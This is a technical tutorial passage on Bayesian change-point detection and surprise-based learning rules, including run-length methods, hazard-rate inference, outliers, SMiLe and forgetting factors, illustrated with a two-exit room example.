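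Adams and MacKay ran the algorithm on three sets of real data. The first was 4,050 measurements of nuclear magnetic response taken during the drilling of a well. The average measurement jumps between layers of rock. The algorithm's run length dropped to zero close to the visible jumps, and its predictions became less certain just after each one because the new run had few data. The other two sets were daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, whose fluctuations changed in size, and the dates of British coal mining disasters from 1851 to 1962, whose rate changed. Adams and MacKay presented the results as plots and did not score them.

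In *On-line Inference for Multiple Change Points Problems*, Fearnhead and Liu derived an equivalent recursion and also used it to reconstruct past switches. They draw the last change point at random from the current weights, then draw the one before it from the weights stored at the time just drawn, and continue back to the start. Repeating this many times gives a sample of complete histories, each appearing in proportion to its probability.

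### Keeping the memory finite

The number of run lengths grows by one with every observation. After 10,000 visits, the two-exit learner would hold 10,000 pairs of counts and would have made about 50 million updates. If it also kept all the past weights, which it needs to reconstruct histories, its memory use would grow with the square of the number of visits.

Most run lengths have almost no weight, so learners can drop them. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the tail of the distribution when its total weight is below a threshold such as 0.0001. The average computation per step then depends on the typical run length rather than on the amount of data, although a very long run still needs a lot of memory.

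Liakoni and colleagues instead keep only the N run lengths with the highest weights. This is exact until there are more than N run lengths. A new run length always starts with a small weight, so the learner may discard it before more evidence arrives. With N = 1, the learner at Beta(91, 11) would keep the fresh start only if γ exceeded one half, which requires S to be above 99. After a right exit, S is never more than 4.64, so this learner would discard the correct hypothesis on every visit and behave exactly like the naive learner. With N = 2, it would follow the four right exits almost perfectly.

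Fearnhead and Liu reduce this risk by discarding at random. Suppose the learner has to cut the four run lengths in the example to three. It keeps the two most likely unchanged and picks one of the others at random, with an 82% chance of keeping the one with weight 0.083 and an 18% chance of keeping the one with weight 0.018. The one it keeps gets their combined weight, 0.102. On average, each run length keeps its original weight. Fearnhead and Liu prove that no cumulative probability changes by more than the weight given to a run length kept at random.

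Particle filtering, the third approach in Liakoni and colleagues, samples whole histories. Each of N particles stores one pair of counts. When an observation arrives, each particle computes γ from its own counts and starts afresh with that probability. The learner also adjusts the particles' weights according to how well they predicted the observation. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it copies the heavy ones and drops the light ones. With 20 particles at Beta(91, 11), there is a 40% chance that none of them starts afresh after the first right exit, and the learner then cannot begin to suspect a change until the second.

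*A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* keeps a few fixed run lengths and turns each into a delta rule, which moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each observation. In *Correction*, Wilson, Nassar and colleagues (2018) reported several errors in that paper, one of which changed some of its results.

The most drastic cut reduces the whole distribution to a single estimate after every observation. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* uses a learner of this kind in a task where people predict numbers between 0 and 300. The numbers scatter around a centre that occasionally jumps to a random place. The learner computes the probability that the centre has just jumped, which is γ for this task, and moves its estimate by a fraction

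learning rate = γ + (1 − γ) × τ

of the prediction error, where τ is the learner's relative uncertainty about the centre. If a jump is certain, the estimate moves all the way to the new number. If a jump is out of the question, the fraction is τ, as in ordinary learning.

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 and the learner expects numbers to fall around 150 with a standard deviation of 10. Then γ is 0.01 for a number at 150, 0.06 at 170, 0.46 at 180 and 0.9996 at 200. A single number can be enough to convince the learner that the environment has changed, unlike a single exit from the two-exit room.

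### Learning the hazard rate

The exact learner must be given the hazard rate h in advance, and its predictions can depend strongly on h. The table repeats the example of three right exits for different values of h, always starting from Beta(91, 11).

| Assumed hazard rate | Estimate for left after one right exit | Probability of a change after three | Estimate for left after three |
|---|---|---|---|
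| 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

A learner that assumes too high a rate overreacts to stray right exits during a stay in A, and one that assumes too low a rate reacts late to a switch to B. The delay is limited because lowering h by a factor of ten lowers the odds of a change by about the same factor, and each further right exit multiplies them by about six. A learner that assumes 0.001 therefore needs only one or two more right exits than one that assumes 0.01 to reach the same odds of a change.

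Liakoni and colleagues tested the effect of assuming a wrong hazard rate in simulations of a learner tracking the average of noisy numbers. With little noise, assuming a rate of 0.04 did little harm to the exact learner even if the true rate was different. Assuming 0.004 did much more harm when the environment switched more often than that. The same mistake mattered less with a lot of noise.

A learner can also infer h from its observations. If it could see the switches, it could count them, just as it counts exits, and hold a Beta belief about h. Since it can't, it needs to track the number of change points so far alongside each run length, which gives about 5,000 combinations after 100 visits instead of 100. *Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2010) adds a level to the run-length method that infers the hazard rate, and also covers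 rates that change over time. This learner could identify change points in both artificial and real data.

Caron, Doucet and Gottardo, in *On-line changepoint detection and parameter estimation with application to genomic data*, addressed the same limitation in Fearnhead and Liu's algorithm. Their version estimates the model's fixed parameters by maximum likelihood as the data arrive. Liakoni and colleagues suggest a simpler scheme in which the learner adjusts its settings after about every ten change points.

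All of these methods need many switches to estimate the hazard rate h precisely. At a hazard rate of 0.01, about ten switches occur in 1,000 visits. Even if a learner could identify every one, its estimate of h would typically be off by about a third.

### Change points and outliers

An outlier is a stray observation, such as a faulty sensor reading, that does not reflect a lasting change. The change-point model does not account for outliers, so the learner interprets them as switches. Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, note that many standard methods add extra change points to fit outliers.

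The number task shows how damaging this can be. Suppose the learner knows the centre is at 150, then sees a 200 followed by another 150. After the 200, it is almost certain that a switch has occurred. After the 150, it gives a probability of 84% to a second switch just before that number, and only 4% to the correct explanation that the centre never moved. One stray number has made it discard almost everything it had learned about the centre.

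The most direct remedy is to include outliers in the model. Liakoni and colleagues point out that if surprising observations are outliers rather than signs of change, exact Bayesian learning uses the same S and the same γ, but in a different formula:

new belief = (1 − γ) × ordinary update + γ × old belief

Here a high S makes the learner ignore the new observation rather than its earlier ones. If 1% of exits are assumed to be outliers, a right exit at Beta(91, 11) lowers the estimate for the left door only to 0.884, compared with 0.859 for the learner that expects change.

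A learner that allows for both switches and outliers can use later observations to tell them apart. Suppose that, in the number task, each number also has a 10% chance of being an outlier that could fall anywhere between 0 and 300. After the 200, the learner puts the probability of a switch at 53%. That probability falls to 4% if the next number is 150 and rises to 99% if it is 200 again. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) extends the run-length method in this way, with a separate variable for outliers.

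Shinohara, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference*, delay the decision between a real change and an outlier without modelling either cause. After a large prediction error, their learner loosens its belief and its assumption about the noise only if the next observation is also surprising. In their simulations, a change-point model with extra information about the task followed real changes faster than this learner but was less stable after outliers.

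Other methods limit the influence of any single observation. Under a normal distribution, the more extreme an observation is, the further it moves the belief, without limit. Fearnhead and Rigaill replace the usual squared error with a loss that stops growing beyond a certain distance, and they prove that only bounded losses can withstand arbitrarily extreme outliers. Their method minimizes the total loss plus a fixed penalty for each change point. Isolating a single outlier takes two change points, one on each side, so it never reduces this sum if the maximum loss is smaller than two penalties.

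*Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (2018) applied the idea to the run-length method by replacing the KL divergence, which Bayes' rule implicitly minimises, with one that gives less weight to extreme observations. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2023) argues that this version is too slow for data that arrive quickly, and offers a faster one with a proof of robustness.

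A learner that resists outliers must react more slowly to real jumps, because the first observation after a jump looks exactly like an outlier.

### Noise and fast change

A learner that sees erratic observations may be in a stable environment where observations are noisy, or in one that changes often but where they are precise. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility* (Piray and Daw, 2021) studies this problem for a quantity that drifts a little at every step instead of jumping. Both noise and drift make the observations more variable, but they should affect learning in opposite ways. With more noise, the learner should move its estimate less after each observation, because each one is less informative. With more drift, it should move its estimate more, because old observations go out of date faster.

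Piray and Daw start from the Kalman filter, which is the exact Bayesian learner for such a quantity when the learner knows the noise and the drift. The filter's learning rate is the fraction of each prediction error by which it moves its estimate. The table shows where this rate settles for the variances they used in their simulations.

| | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Drift variance 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
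| Drift variance 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

A learner that can't represent changing noise will mistake it for changing drift, and vice versa. In simulations described in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, a learner that couldn't represent changing noise raised its learning rate when the noise increased, instead of lowering it. A learner that couldn't represent changing drift lowered its learning rate when the drift increased, instead of raising it.

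A learner can tell drift from noise by the order of the observations, because drift makes successive observations more alike and noise makes them less alike. If v is the variance of the drift and s that of the noise, the difference between one observation and the next has a variance of v + 2s, and successive differences have a covariance of −s. For example, v = 1.5 with s = 1 and v = 0.5 with s = 1.5 both give differences with a variance of 3.5, but the covariance is −1 in the first case and −1.5 in the second. Piray and Daw built a learner that estimates noise and drift together, using a particle filter. In their simulations, it recovered both and adjusted its learning rate in the right direction.

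Piray and Daw note that noise can't vary independently when there are only two outcomes, because the probability of one outcome fixes the variance. In the two-exit example, a learner may instead confuse a constant room, where the left door always opens with probability 0.5, and a switching room, where that probability keeps changing between 0.9 and 0.1. Both produce equal numbers of left and right exits in the long run, but they differ in how often an exit repeats the previous one. Exits repeat 50% of the time in the constant room, while in the switching room they repeat 81% of the time at a hazard rate of 0.01, 63% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.4.

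A learner needs about 10 visits to find a difference of two standard errors from one half at a hazard rate of 0.01, 60 at 0.3 and 240 at 0.4. At 0.5, no number of visits is enough. But the mistake matters less as the rooms become harder to distinguish, because following the switches then helps less.

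## Discounting old beliefs when an observation is surprising

The exact learner needs a hazard rate and, in principle, a separate pair of counts for every run length. Faraji and colleagues designed a rule for a learner that has neither. This learner knows that its model is too simple and will sometimes be wrong, but it does not know how often the world changes or how many environments there are. It holds a single belief, and the more surprising an observation is, the less of that belief it keeps.

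### Surprise and confidence

The rule needs a measure of surprise that takes the learner's confidence into account. Confidence-corrected surprise compares the present belief with the belief of an imaginary newcomer who starts from a flat prior, with equal weight on every value of θ, and has seen only the latest observation:

S = KL(present belief, newcomer's belief)

In the two-exit room, a newcomer who sees one right exit moves from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(1, 2). The confidence-corrected surprise of a right exit for a learner at Beta(91, 11) is therefore KL(Beta(91, 11), Beta(1, 2)) = 3.67 nats.

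Faraji and colleagues illustrate the idea with coworkers waiting to hear which of four candidates will become chief executive. One coworker is 75% sure of the first candidate and gives the second the other 25%. Another has no opinion and gives each candidate 25%. If the second candidate wins, both have a Shannon surprise of 1.39 nats. But the first coworker's confidence-corrected surprise is 0.82 nats higher (0.75 × ln 3), because that coworker had committed to a different outcome.

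The KL divergence can be split into parts. Bayes' rule says that the likelihood equals the probability of the observation times the new belief divided by the old one. Substituting this into the definition gives

S = Shannon surprise + Bayesian surprise + confidence + a term that depends only on the observation

Bayesian surprise is KL(old belief, new belief), where the new belief comes from ordinary Bayesian updating. It measures how much the observation changes the learner's belief. Confidence is the negative entropy of the old belief, which is the average logarithm of its density. Confidence is 0 for Beta(1, 1) and grows as the belief narrows. In the two-exit room, the last term is ln(1/2) = −0.69 for both doors.

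| Belief | Exit | Shannon | Bayesian | Confidence | Last term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | Either | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| Beta(101, 101) | Either | 0.69 | 0.00 | 1.93 | −0.69 | 1.93 |
| Beta(91, 11) | Left | 0.11 | 0.00 | 2.09 | −0.69 | 1.51 |
| Beta(91, 11) | Right | 2.23 | 0.04 | 2.09 | −0.69 | 3.67 |

The first two learners both expect each door to open half the time, but the experienced one has six times the surprise of the other. In the third row, the learner has a higher surprise at a left exit than a beginner does, even though it gave that exit a probability of 0.89 and the beginner gave it 0.5. Confidence raises surprise even when the observation agrees with the belief, because one exit can only support a broad belief, and every narrow belief is far from a broad one.

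### Deriving the SMiLe rule

Faraji and colleagues require that an observation should be no more surprising if it occurs again straight after the learner has updated its belief. The update that reduces the second surprise most is to adopt the newcomer's belief, which brings S down to zero. But this discards everything the learner knew before. They therefore limit how far the belief may move. The learner picks the new belief q that minimises

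KL(q, newcomer's belief)

subject to KL(q, old belief) ≤ B, where B is the largest change allowed.

To solve this, put a price c on each nat of movement away from the old belief and minimise KL(q, newcomer's belief) + c × KL(q, old belief). The newcomer's belief is proportional to the likelihood. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to q is zero at each θ, which gives

ln q − ln(likelihood) + c × (ln q − ln(old belief)) = constant

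Solving for q and writing γ for 1 ÷ (1 + c) gives the SMiLe rule, short for "surprise minimization learning":

new belief ∝ likelihood^γ × old belief^(1 − γ)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and the learner rescales the result so that it sums to 1. Both divergences are convex in q, so the solution is unique. If B is zero, γ is 0 and the belief doesn't change. γ increases with B and reaches 1 when B equals KL(newcomer's belief, old belief), at which point the learner starts afresh from the latest observation.

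Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies the likelihood by the old belief, each with an exponent of 1. In the SMiLe rule the two exponents always add up to 1, so no value of γ makes it equivalent to ordinary Bayesian learning, even when the observation is exactly what the learner expected.

### How surprise sets the limit

A more surprising observation should allow a larger change. Faraji and colleagues choose

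B = mS ÷ (1 + mS) × KL(newcomer's belief, old belief)

The number m sets how willing the learner is to change its mind. If m is 0, the belief never moves. The fraction rises with S but never reaches 1, so even a very surprising observation leaves some trace of the old belief. They chose this formula because it is simple and do not claim that it is optimal. They think any limit that rises with surprise in a reasonable way would do, although a sudden step would force an all-or-nothing choice between the old belief and the latest observation.

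The learner does not need to know the hazard rate, but someone still has to choose m. Faraji and colleagues set m to 0.1 in their algorithms and treat it as a trait that differs from person to person. They add that one could also search for the best m for a given simulated environment.

The rule is simplest when the learner tracks the centre of noisy numbers and its uncertainty about the centre equals the spread of the numbers. The surprise S is then the squared prediction error divided by twice the variance, and γ = √(mS / (1 + mS)). The estimate moves by a fraction γ of the error. With m = 0.1, γ is 0.22 for an error of one standard deviation, 0.56 for three and 0.75 for five.

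### The algorithm for Dirichlet counts

For a learner that keeps Dirichlet counts, the newcomer's counts are 1 for every outcome and 2 for the outcome that has just occurred. After each observation, the learner updates the row of counts for the state it has left, in four steps:

1. It computes S, the KL divergence from its own Dirichlet distribution to the newcomer's.
2. It computes the KL divergence in the opposite direction and multiplies it by mS ÷ (1 + mS) to get the limit B.
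3. It searches for the γ that moves its belief by exactly B.
4. It replaces each count by (1 − γ) × old count + γ × newcomer's count.

The last step is the SMiLe rule. Raising one Dirichlet distribution to a power and multiplying it by another Dirichlet distribution gives a weighted average of their counts.

Suppose a learner in the two-exit room has counts of 1.9 for left and 1.1 for right, and that m = 0.1. A right exit has a surprise of 0.79. The divergence in the opposite direction is 0.81, so B is 0.059 and γ is 0.27. The new counts are 1.65 and 1.35. With the same starting counts, a left exit has a surprise of only 0.01 and gives γ = 0.03, which barely changes the counts.

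### A belief that never narrows

The fourth step also fixes how confident the learner can become. With K possible outcomes, the newcomer's counts add up to K + 1, so

new total = (1 − γ) × old total + γ × (K + 1)

A learner that starts with a count of 1 for each of the K outcomes has a total count of K. Each update moves the total closer to K + 1 but never past it. In the two-exit room, the total stays between 2 and 3 however many exits the learner sees. In the maze, where each room has 15 possible successors, it stays between 15 and 16. A naive learner's total would be 102 after 100 visits to the two-exit room.

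The standard deviation of the SMiLe learner's belief about the left door therefore never falls below 0.236, compared with 0.289 at the start. The belief's mean would be a poor estimate because it always lies between 1/3 and 2/3. In the maze, the mean could never exceed 1/8, although each door that leads somewhere has a probability of 1/4.

Faraji and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting 1 from every count before dividing by the total. (They also add a tiny number to each, to avoid dividing by zero at the start.) This gives the peak of the belief rather than its mean. Counts of 1.9 and 1.1 then mean an estimate of 0.9 for the left door. Once the total is close to K + 1, the estimate follows a simple rule:

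new estimate = (1 − γ) × old estimate + γ × (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not)

This is a delta rule with a fraction that depends on surprise, so the influence of old observations fades quickly. Starting from 0.9, three right exits in a row lower the estimate to 0.65, then 0.52, then 0.43. The exact learner reached 0.44 after the same three exits.

The drawback appears during long stays. In environment A, where the true probability of a left exit is 0.9, a left exit raises an estimate of 0.9 by about 0.003, but a right exit lowers it by about 0.25. Left exits are nine times as common, which is not enough to make up the difference, so the estimate drifts down. The rises and falls balance only at about 0.76. A learner using m = 0.1 would hover around that value because it gives rare outcomes more weight than common ones.

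Faraji and colleagues accept this limitation and say they did not design the rule for environments that hardly change. They value the remaining uncertainty because it lets the learner notice a change even after a long stable period. Liakoni and colleagues found both effects in simulations, where the rule's error was low immediately after a change and high later.

### Variational SMiLe

Liakoni and colleagues changed the rule so that the learner can still accumulate evidence. The exact learner takes a weighted sum of the ordinary Bayesian update and the fresh start. Variational SMiLe averages the logarithms of these two beliefs instead, so a single set of counts can still represent the result:

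ln(new belief) = (1 − γ) × ln(ordinary update) + γ × ln(fresh start) + constant

The ordinary update is proportional to the likelihood times the old belief, and the fresh start to the likelihood times the prior. The two shares of the likelihood add up to one whole likelihood, so

new belief ∝ likelihood × old belief^(1 − γ) × prior^γ

For Dirichlet counts, this becomes

new count = (1 − γ) × old count + γ × prior count + (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not)

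Variational SMiLe shrinks the old counts towards the prior, then adds the new observation at full weight. The original rule gave the new observation only the weight γ. If γ is 0, Variational SMiLe is ordinary counting.

The adaptation rate has the same formula as in exact learning, with the Bayes factor surprise as S. In exact learning m is the odds of a switch, but here it is a free parameter that can be tuned to each environment.

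The rule also solves an optimisation problem that reverses the roles in the original. The learner looks for the belief closest to the ordinary update, subject to a limit on its distance from the fresh start. More surprise tightens this limit and pulls the belief towards the fresh start, whereas in the original rule it loosened the limit on how far the learner could move from its old belief. Liakoni and colleagues note that, unless the hazard rate is 0 or 1, only simulations show that the approximate belief stays close to the exact one.

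### Three right exits with Variational SMiLe

In the table, Variational SMiLe performs the same task as the exact learner, with m = 0.1 and a starting belief of Beta(91, 11). The exact learner assumes a hazard rate of 0.01.

| Right exits in a row | γ | Total count | Estimate for left | Naive estimate | Exact estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 102 | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 71 | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.859 |
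| 2 | 0.29 | 52 | 0.855 | 0.875 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 40 | 0.830 | 0.867 | 0.436 |

The estimate hardly moves at first, but the total count falls by more than half. The learner is now less confident, so each later exit changes its estimate more. If the right exits continue, the estimate drops below one half after 13 of them, whereas the naive learner would need 81.

The exact learner needs only three, because it keeps the fresh start as a separate hypothesis whose weight can grow. Variational SMiLe has to merge the two hypotheses into one Beta distribution at every step, and it does so by averaging their logarithms, which favors the narrower one. A weighted sum of the ordinary update and the fresh start, with γ = 0.32, would have a mean of 0.71 after the first right exit. Averaging the logarithms gives a mean of 0.876, because the result is large only where both beliefs are large, and the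 narrow belief is almost zero outside a small range around 0.9.

An exit also produces little surprise because there are only two possibilities. The first right exit has an S of 4.64, while in the number task of the previous section, the number 200 has an S of about 22,000 for a learner that expects numbers around 150. Starting from a flat belief, the surprise under the original rule also cannot exceed 1 nat for an exit, while for a number it grows with the square of the error.

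Setting m = 0.1 corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.09, much higher than the exact learner's 0.01. With m = 0.01, Variational SMiLe would still be at 0.864 after three right exits, almost the same as the naive learner. For it to react at a useful speed, m has to be set as if switches were more common than they are.

Discounting also makes the estimate less stable when no switch has occurred. A learner that had used m = 0.1 throughout its stay in A could never have built up a total count of 102. If its estimate is near 0.9, γ averages about 0.08, and its total settles around 14. From Beta(12.6, 1.4), which has the same mean of 0.9, three right exits lower its estimate to 0.79, 0.71 and 0.63. It adapts to a switch much faster than in the table, but a single stray right exit also lowers its estimate by 0.11. With m = 0.01, the total would settle around 105.

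The learner can therefore trade speed against stability by changing m. In the original rule, m affects how fast the estimate moves, but the total count stays below K + 1 for any value of m.

### The classification of surprise measures

The two rules use different kinds of surprise, and many others exist. The 18 definitions in Modirshanechi and colleagues are versions of ten measures.

Definitions of surprise differ in how much of the learner's belief they use. Some use only a single predicted value, which they compare with what happened. Others use the probability that the learner gave to the observation. The rest, including confidence-corrected surprise and Bayesian surprise, use the whole distribution over θ.

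A separate classification sorts the definitions of surprise by what they measure. Prediction surprise is high when an observation was unlikely or far from the predicted value. Change-point detection surprise is high when the observation suggests that the environment has switched. Confidence-corrected surprise explicitly accounts for how sure the learner was. Information gain measures how much the observation changed the learner's belief or predictions. The table applies at least one measure from each category to the right exit at Beta(91, 11), for a learner that does not expect switches.

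| Measure | Category | Value for the right exit | Refers to the updated belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | Prediction | 0.89 | No |
| Shannon surprise | Prediction | 2.23 nats | No |
| Bayes factor surprise | Change-point detection | 4.64 (a ratio) | No |
| Confidence-corrected surprise | Confidence-corrected | 3.67 nats | No |
| Bayesian surprise | Information gain | 0.04 nats | Yes |
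| Postdictive surprise | Information gain | 0.0004 nats | Yes |

Postdictive surprise is the KL divergence between the learner's predictions for the next exit before and after the update. Both kinds of information gain are tiny here because adding one count to 102 changes little. A learner that relied on them to detect a switch would react least when it was most confident in an outdated belief.

Some measures of surprise have different formulas but always rank observations in the same order, so no experiment that compares rankings can distinguish them. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that Bayes factor surprise and Shannon surprise rank observations identically if the prior gives every outcome the same probability, as it does in the two-exit room. Confidence-corrected surprise ranks them differently. For example, a left exit at Beta(91, 11) has a lower Shannon surprise than either exit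 at Beta(1, 1), but a higher confidence-corrected surprise.

Modirshanechi and colleagues put only two definitions in the confidence-corrected category. The original uses a flat prior, and their own replaces it with the learner's actual starting belief. The two are the same for a learner that starts from Beta(1, 1), but not for one that starts from Beta(3, 3).

A learner must be able to compute surprise before it changes its belief if surprise is to control the size of the change. Faraji and colleagues say their measure allows this, which they consider an advantage over Bayesian surprise, because a learner can evaluate Bayesian surprise only after updating. They note that the brain's electrical response to an unexpected event appears within 400 milliseconds, and their working hypothesis is that the brain evaluates surprise before it learns.

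However, a learner could compute Bayesian surprise before updating its belief, using a formula in Modirshanechi and colleagues. The formula averages the observation's Shannon surprise under each value of θ, weighted by the old belief, and subtracts its Shannon surprise under the learner's overall prediction. For the right exit at Beta(91, 11), this gives 2.268 − 2.227 = 0.041 nats. Bayesian surprise shrinks as confidence grows, which is its weakness as a signal for discounting old beliefs.

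## Fixed and self-adjusting forgetting rates

A learner can follow the switches without measuring surprise. Variational SMiLe shrinks the old counts by a different proportion after each exit. The simplest alternative shrinks them by the same proportion every time:

new count = λ × old count + (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not)

The forgetting factor λ (lambda) is a number below 1. An exit that the learner saw k visits ago counts as λ^k exits. With λ = 0.95, an exit counts as 0.60 after ten visits, but only 0.006 after 100. The learner never tries to detect a switch, and exits from the old environment count for less with each new visit.

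### Speed against noise

On each visit the total count loses a fraction 1 − λ and gains 1. It settles where these balance, at 1 ÷ (1 − λ), which is 20 for λ = 0.95 and 100 for λ = 0.99. This number is the learner's effective memory. Moens and Zénon (2019), in *Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection*, point out that it limits how certain the learner can become. With a memory of 20 and an estimate of 0.9, the belief keeps a standard deviation of about 0.065 however long the stay lasts.

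Once the total has settled, the update becomes a delta rule that moves the estimate by a constant fraction, 1 − λ, of each error.

After a switch, the gap between the estimate and the new true value shrinks on average by a factor λ per visit. Closing 90% of the gap takes ln 0.1 ÷ ln λ visits, which is 45 for λ = 0.95 and 229 for λ = 0.99.

The price of speed is noise. If V is the variance of the estimate during a long stay and p the true probability, one more visit changes V to λ²V + (1 − λ)² × p(1 − p). Setting this equal to V gives

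V = (1 − λ) ÷ (1 + λ) × p(1 − p)

*Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (Jiang and Bodenham, 2026) gives the same formula for the exponentially weighted moving average, which Roberts proposed in 1959 to detect a shift in an average. In the two-exit room, the estimate's standard deviation is 0.048 for λ = 0.95 and 0.021 for λ = 0.99.

The table assumes the room alternates between A and B every 100 visits. The last column gives the average squared gap between the estimate and the true probability of a left exit.

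| λ | Effective memory | Wobble in a long stay | Visits to close 90% of the gap | Average estimate at the end of a stay in A | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.100 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.028 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.069 | 22 | 0.90 | 0.038 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.048 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.067 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.021 | 229 | 0.69 | 0.150 |
| 1 (naive, in the long run) | Unlimited | 0 | Never | 0.50 | 0.160 |

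With λ = 0.99, the room switches back long before the learner catches up. The learner's estimate swings between about 0.31 and 0.69, and its error is nearly as large as the naive learner's.

For λ close to 1, each switch adds a squared error of about 0.8² × memory ÷ 2, and each visit adds about 0.09 ÷ (2 × memory) of noise. The total over a stay of 100 visits is smallest at a memory of only about four. For a stay of 10,000 visits, the best memory is still only about 38, because it grows with the square root of the length of the stay. A smaller change also lengthens the best memory. If the left door opened with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the best memory for stays of 100 visits would be about 25.

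A somewhat longer memory would be better under log loss. With λ = 0.8, four left exits in a row raise the estimated probability of a left exit from 0.9 to 0.96, so a right exit then has a Shannon surprise of 3.2 nats instead of 2.3.

### Windows and discounted beliefs

A learner can also forget by using a sliding window, which estimates the probability from only the last W visits. With a window of 39 visits, the estimate fluctuates exactly as much as it does with discounting at λ = 0.95. After a switch, the discounted estimate is closer to the new probability for about the first 31 visits, because it gives the latest exits extra weight. The window estimate is closer from then on, and after 39 visits it no longer includes any exits from before the switch, while the discounted estimate always gives them some weight. The window learner has to store 39 exits, while the discounting learner stores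 two counts.

The discounted count is a weighted average of the counts in sliding windows of every length. A window of length m has weight (1 − λ)λ^(m − 1), and the average window length, 1 ÷ (1 − λ), is the effective memory. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* (2026) applies this decomposition to a learner's regret, its extra loss compared with the best fixed prediction. Discounted regret, which gives older losses less weight, is a weighted average of the regrets over all periods that end now, so a learner with low regret over every period also has low discounted regret.

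In terms of beliefs, forgetting means raising the old belief to a power below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. This flattens the belief but keeps its peak in place. A safer version, called stabilised forgetting, replaces what the learner forgets with the prior:

new belief ∝ likelihood × old belief^λ × prior^(1 − λ)

This is the Variational SMiLe update with γ fixed at 1 − λ. The counts decay towards the prior's counts instead of zero, so if the learner also discounts its counts for rooms it has not visited for a long time, it returns to its starting belief about them. A Beta(1, 1) prior also pulls the estimate towards 0.5, so with λ = 0.95 the average estimate during a long stay in A is 0.864 instead of 0.9.

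### Several memories at once

No fixed forgetting rate is best in every environment. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) makes this precise for a learner that repeatedly chooses among options and judges them by a sliding window of recent results. The proof considers the learner's performance on a stable problem, where forgetting hurts performance, and on a problem that changes once, where a long window hurts it. The learner's score is the worse of the two results.

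Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, prove an upper limit on the total squared error of a learner that combines several forecasts and discounts its past errors. The limit exceeds the error of any slowly or suddenly changing combination of the forecasts by two main terms. One is proportional to the number of steps divided by the memory, and the other to the memory times the total movement of the best combination. The theorem assumes bounded data and coefficients but no model of the switches. The memory that balances the two terms again grows with the square root of the time between changes.

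The learner doesn't know how much the world will change, so Wang and colleagues run several forgetting factors in parallel and give more weight to those that would have improved the past combined predictions. Spacing the memories by equal ratios keeps the number of learners small. In the two-exit room, eleven learners with memories of 5, 10, 20 and so on up to 5,120 would cover stays of very different lengths. One of them is always within a factor of about 1.4 of the best memory in that range, which raises the error by at most about 6%.

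The theorem compares the combined prediction with the best single memory length for the whole period. The combined prediction's extra loss grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the extra loss per step shrinks toward zero. However, a learner that used a long memory during stays and a short one after switches could do better than the best single memory length.

### Learning how much to forget

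Moens and Zénon's learner uses stabilised forgetting and infers λ from its observations, keeping a separate belief about λ. Suppose the learner's belief about the exits is Beta(91, 11). The probability of a right exit is then 0.108 if λ is 1, 0.167 if λ is 0.1, and 0.5 if λ is 0, when only the prior remains. A right exit is therefore evidence for a low λ, and a left exit for a high one.

Inferring λ recreates the original problem, because during a long stable period the learner becomes so sure that λ is high that it ignores signs of a change. Moens and Zénon add a second forgetting factor, which pulls the belief about λ back towards its prior, and the learner infers this factor too. Exact inference is then intractable, so the learner approximates its joint belief with three separate beliefs, one about the environment and one about each forgetting factor.

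They simulated four such learners on numbers with a standard deviation of 1, whose centre jumped from 3 to −3 after either 100 or 900 observations. The learners differed only in their priors for how much memory to keep at each level. The best learner after both training lengths had priors favouring a long memory for the environment, with λ around 0.9, and a short memory for λ itself, with the second factor around 0.1. It did best because it could lower λ quickly when the centre jumped.

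Unlike some models that adjust only the speed of learning, this learner also estimates the noise. Moens and Zénon showed the difference with 200 low-variance observations followed by 200 with much higher variance. The hierarchical Gaussian filter, a popular model in which the rate of drift itself drifts, treated the extra noise as instability. Their learner inferred instability only at the change. The test is small and suits their design's strengths, but it shows the same confusion between noise and change that Piray and Daw describe.

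Jiang and Bodenham adjust λ without a prior over it. Their method computes the squared distance between each new observation and the discounted average of past ones. It then calculates how this distance would have changed if every earlier λ had been slightly higher, and moves λ a small step in the direction that would have reduced the distance. The average can cover many features of the data at once, so the method responds to changes in the whole distribution as well as in its centre.

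In the two-exit room, the features are the exits themselves. With λ = 0.95 in a long stay, the slope of the expected squared error with respect to λ is −0.05, because a longer memory would reduce the wobble slightly. Ten visits after a switch, the slope is about +4.8, because a longer memory would have kept more of the old exits in the average. If each update moves λ against the slope by 0.01 times the slope's size, λ rises by about 0.0005 per visit during a long stay and falls by about 0.05 on the visit ten after a switch. On the first visit after a switch, the expected slope is still close to −0.05, and it becomes large only when errors continue in the same direction.

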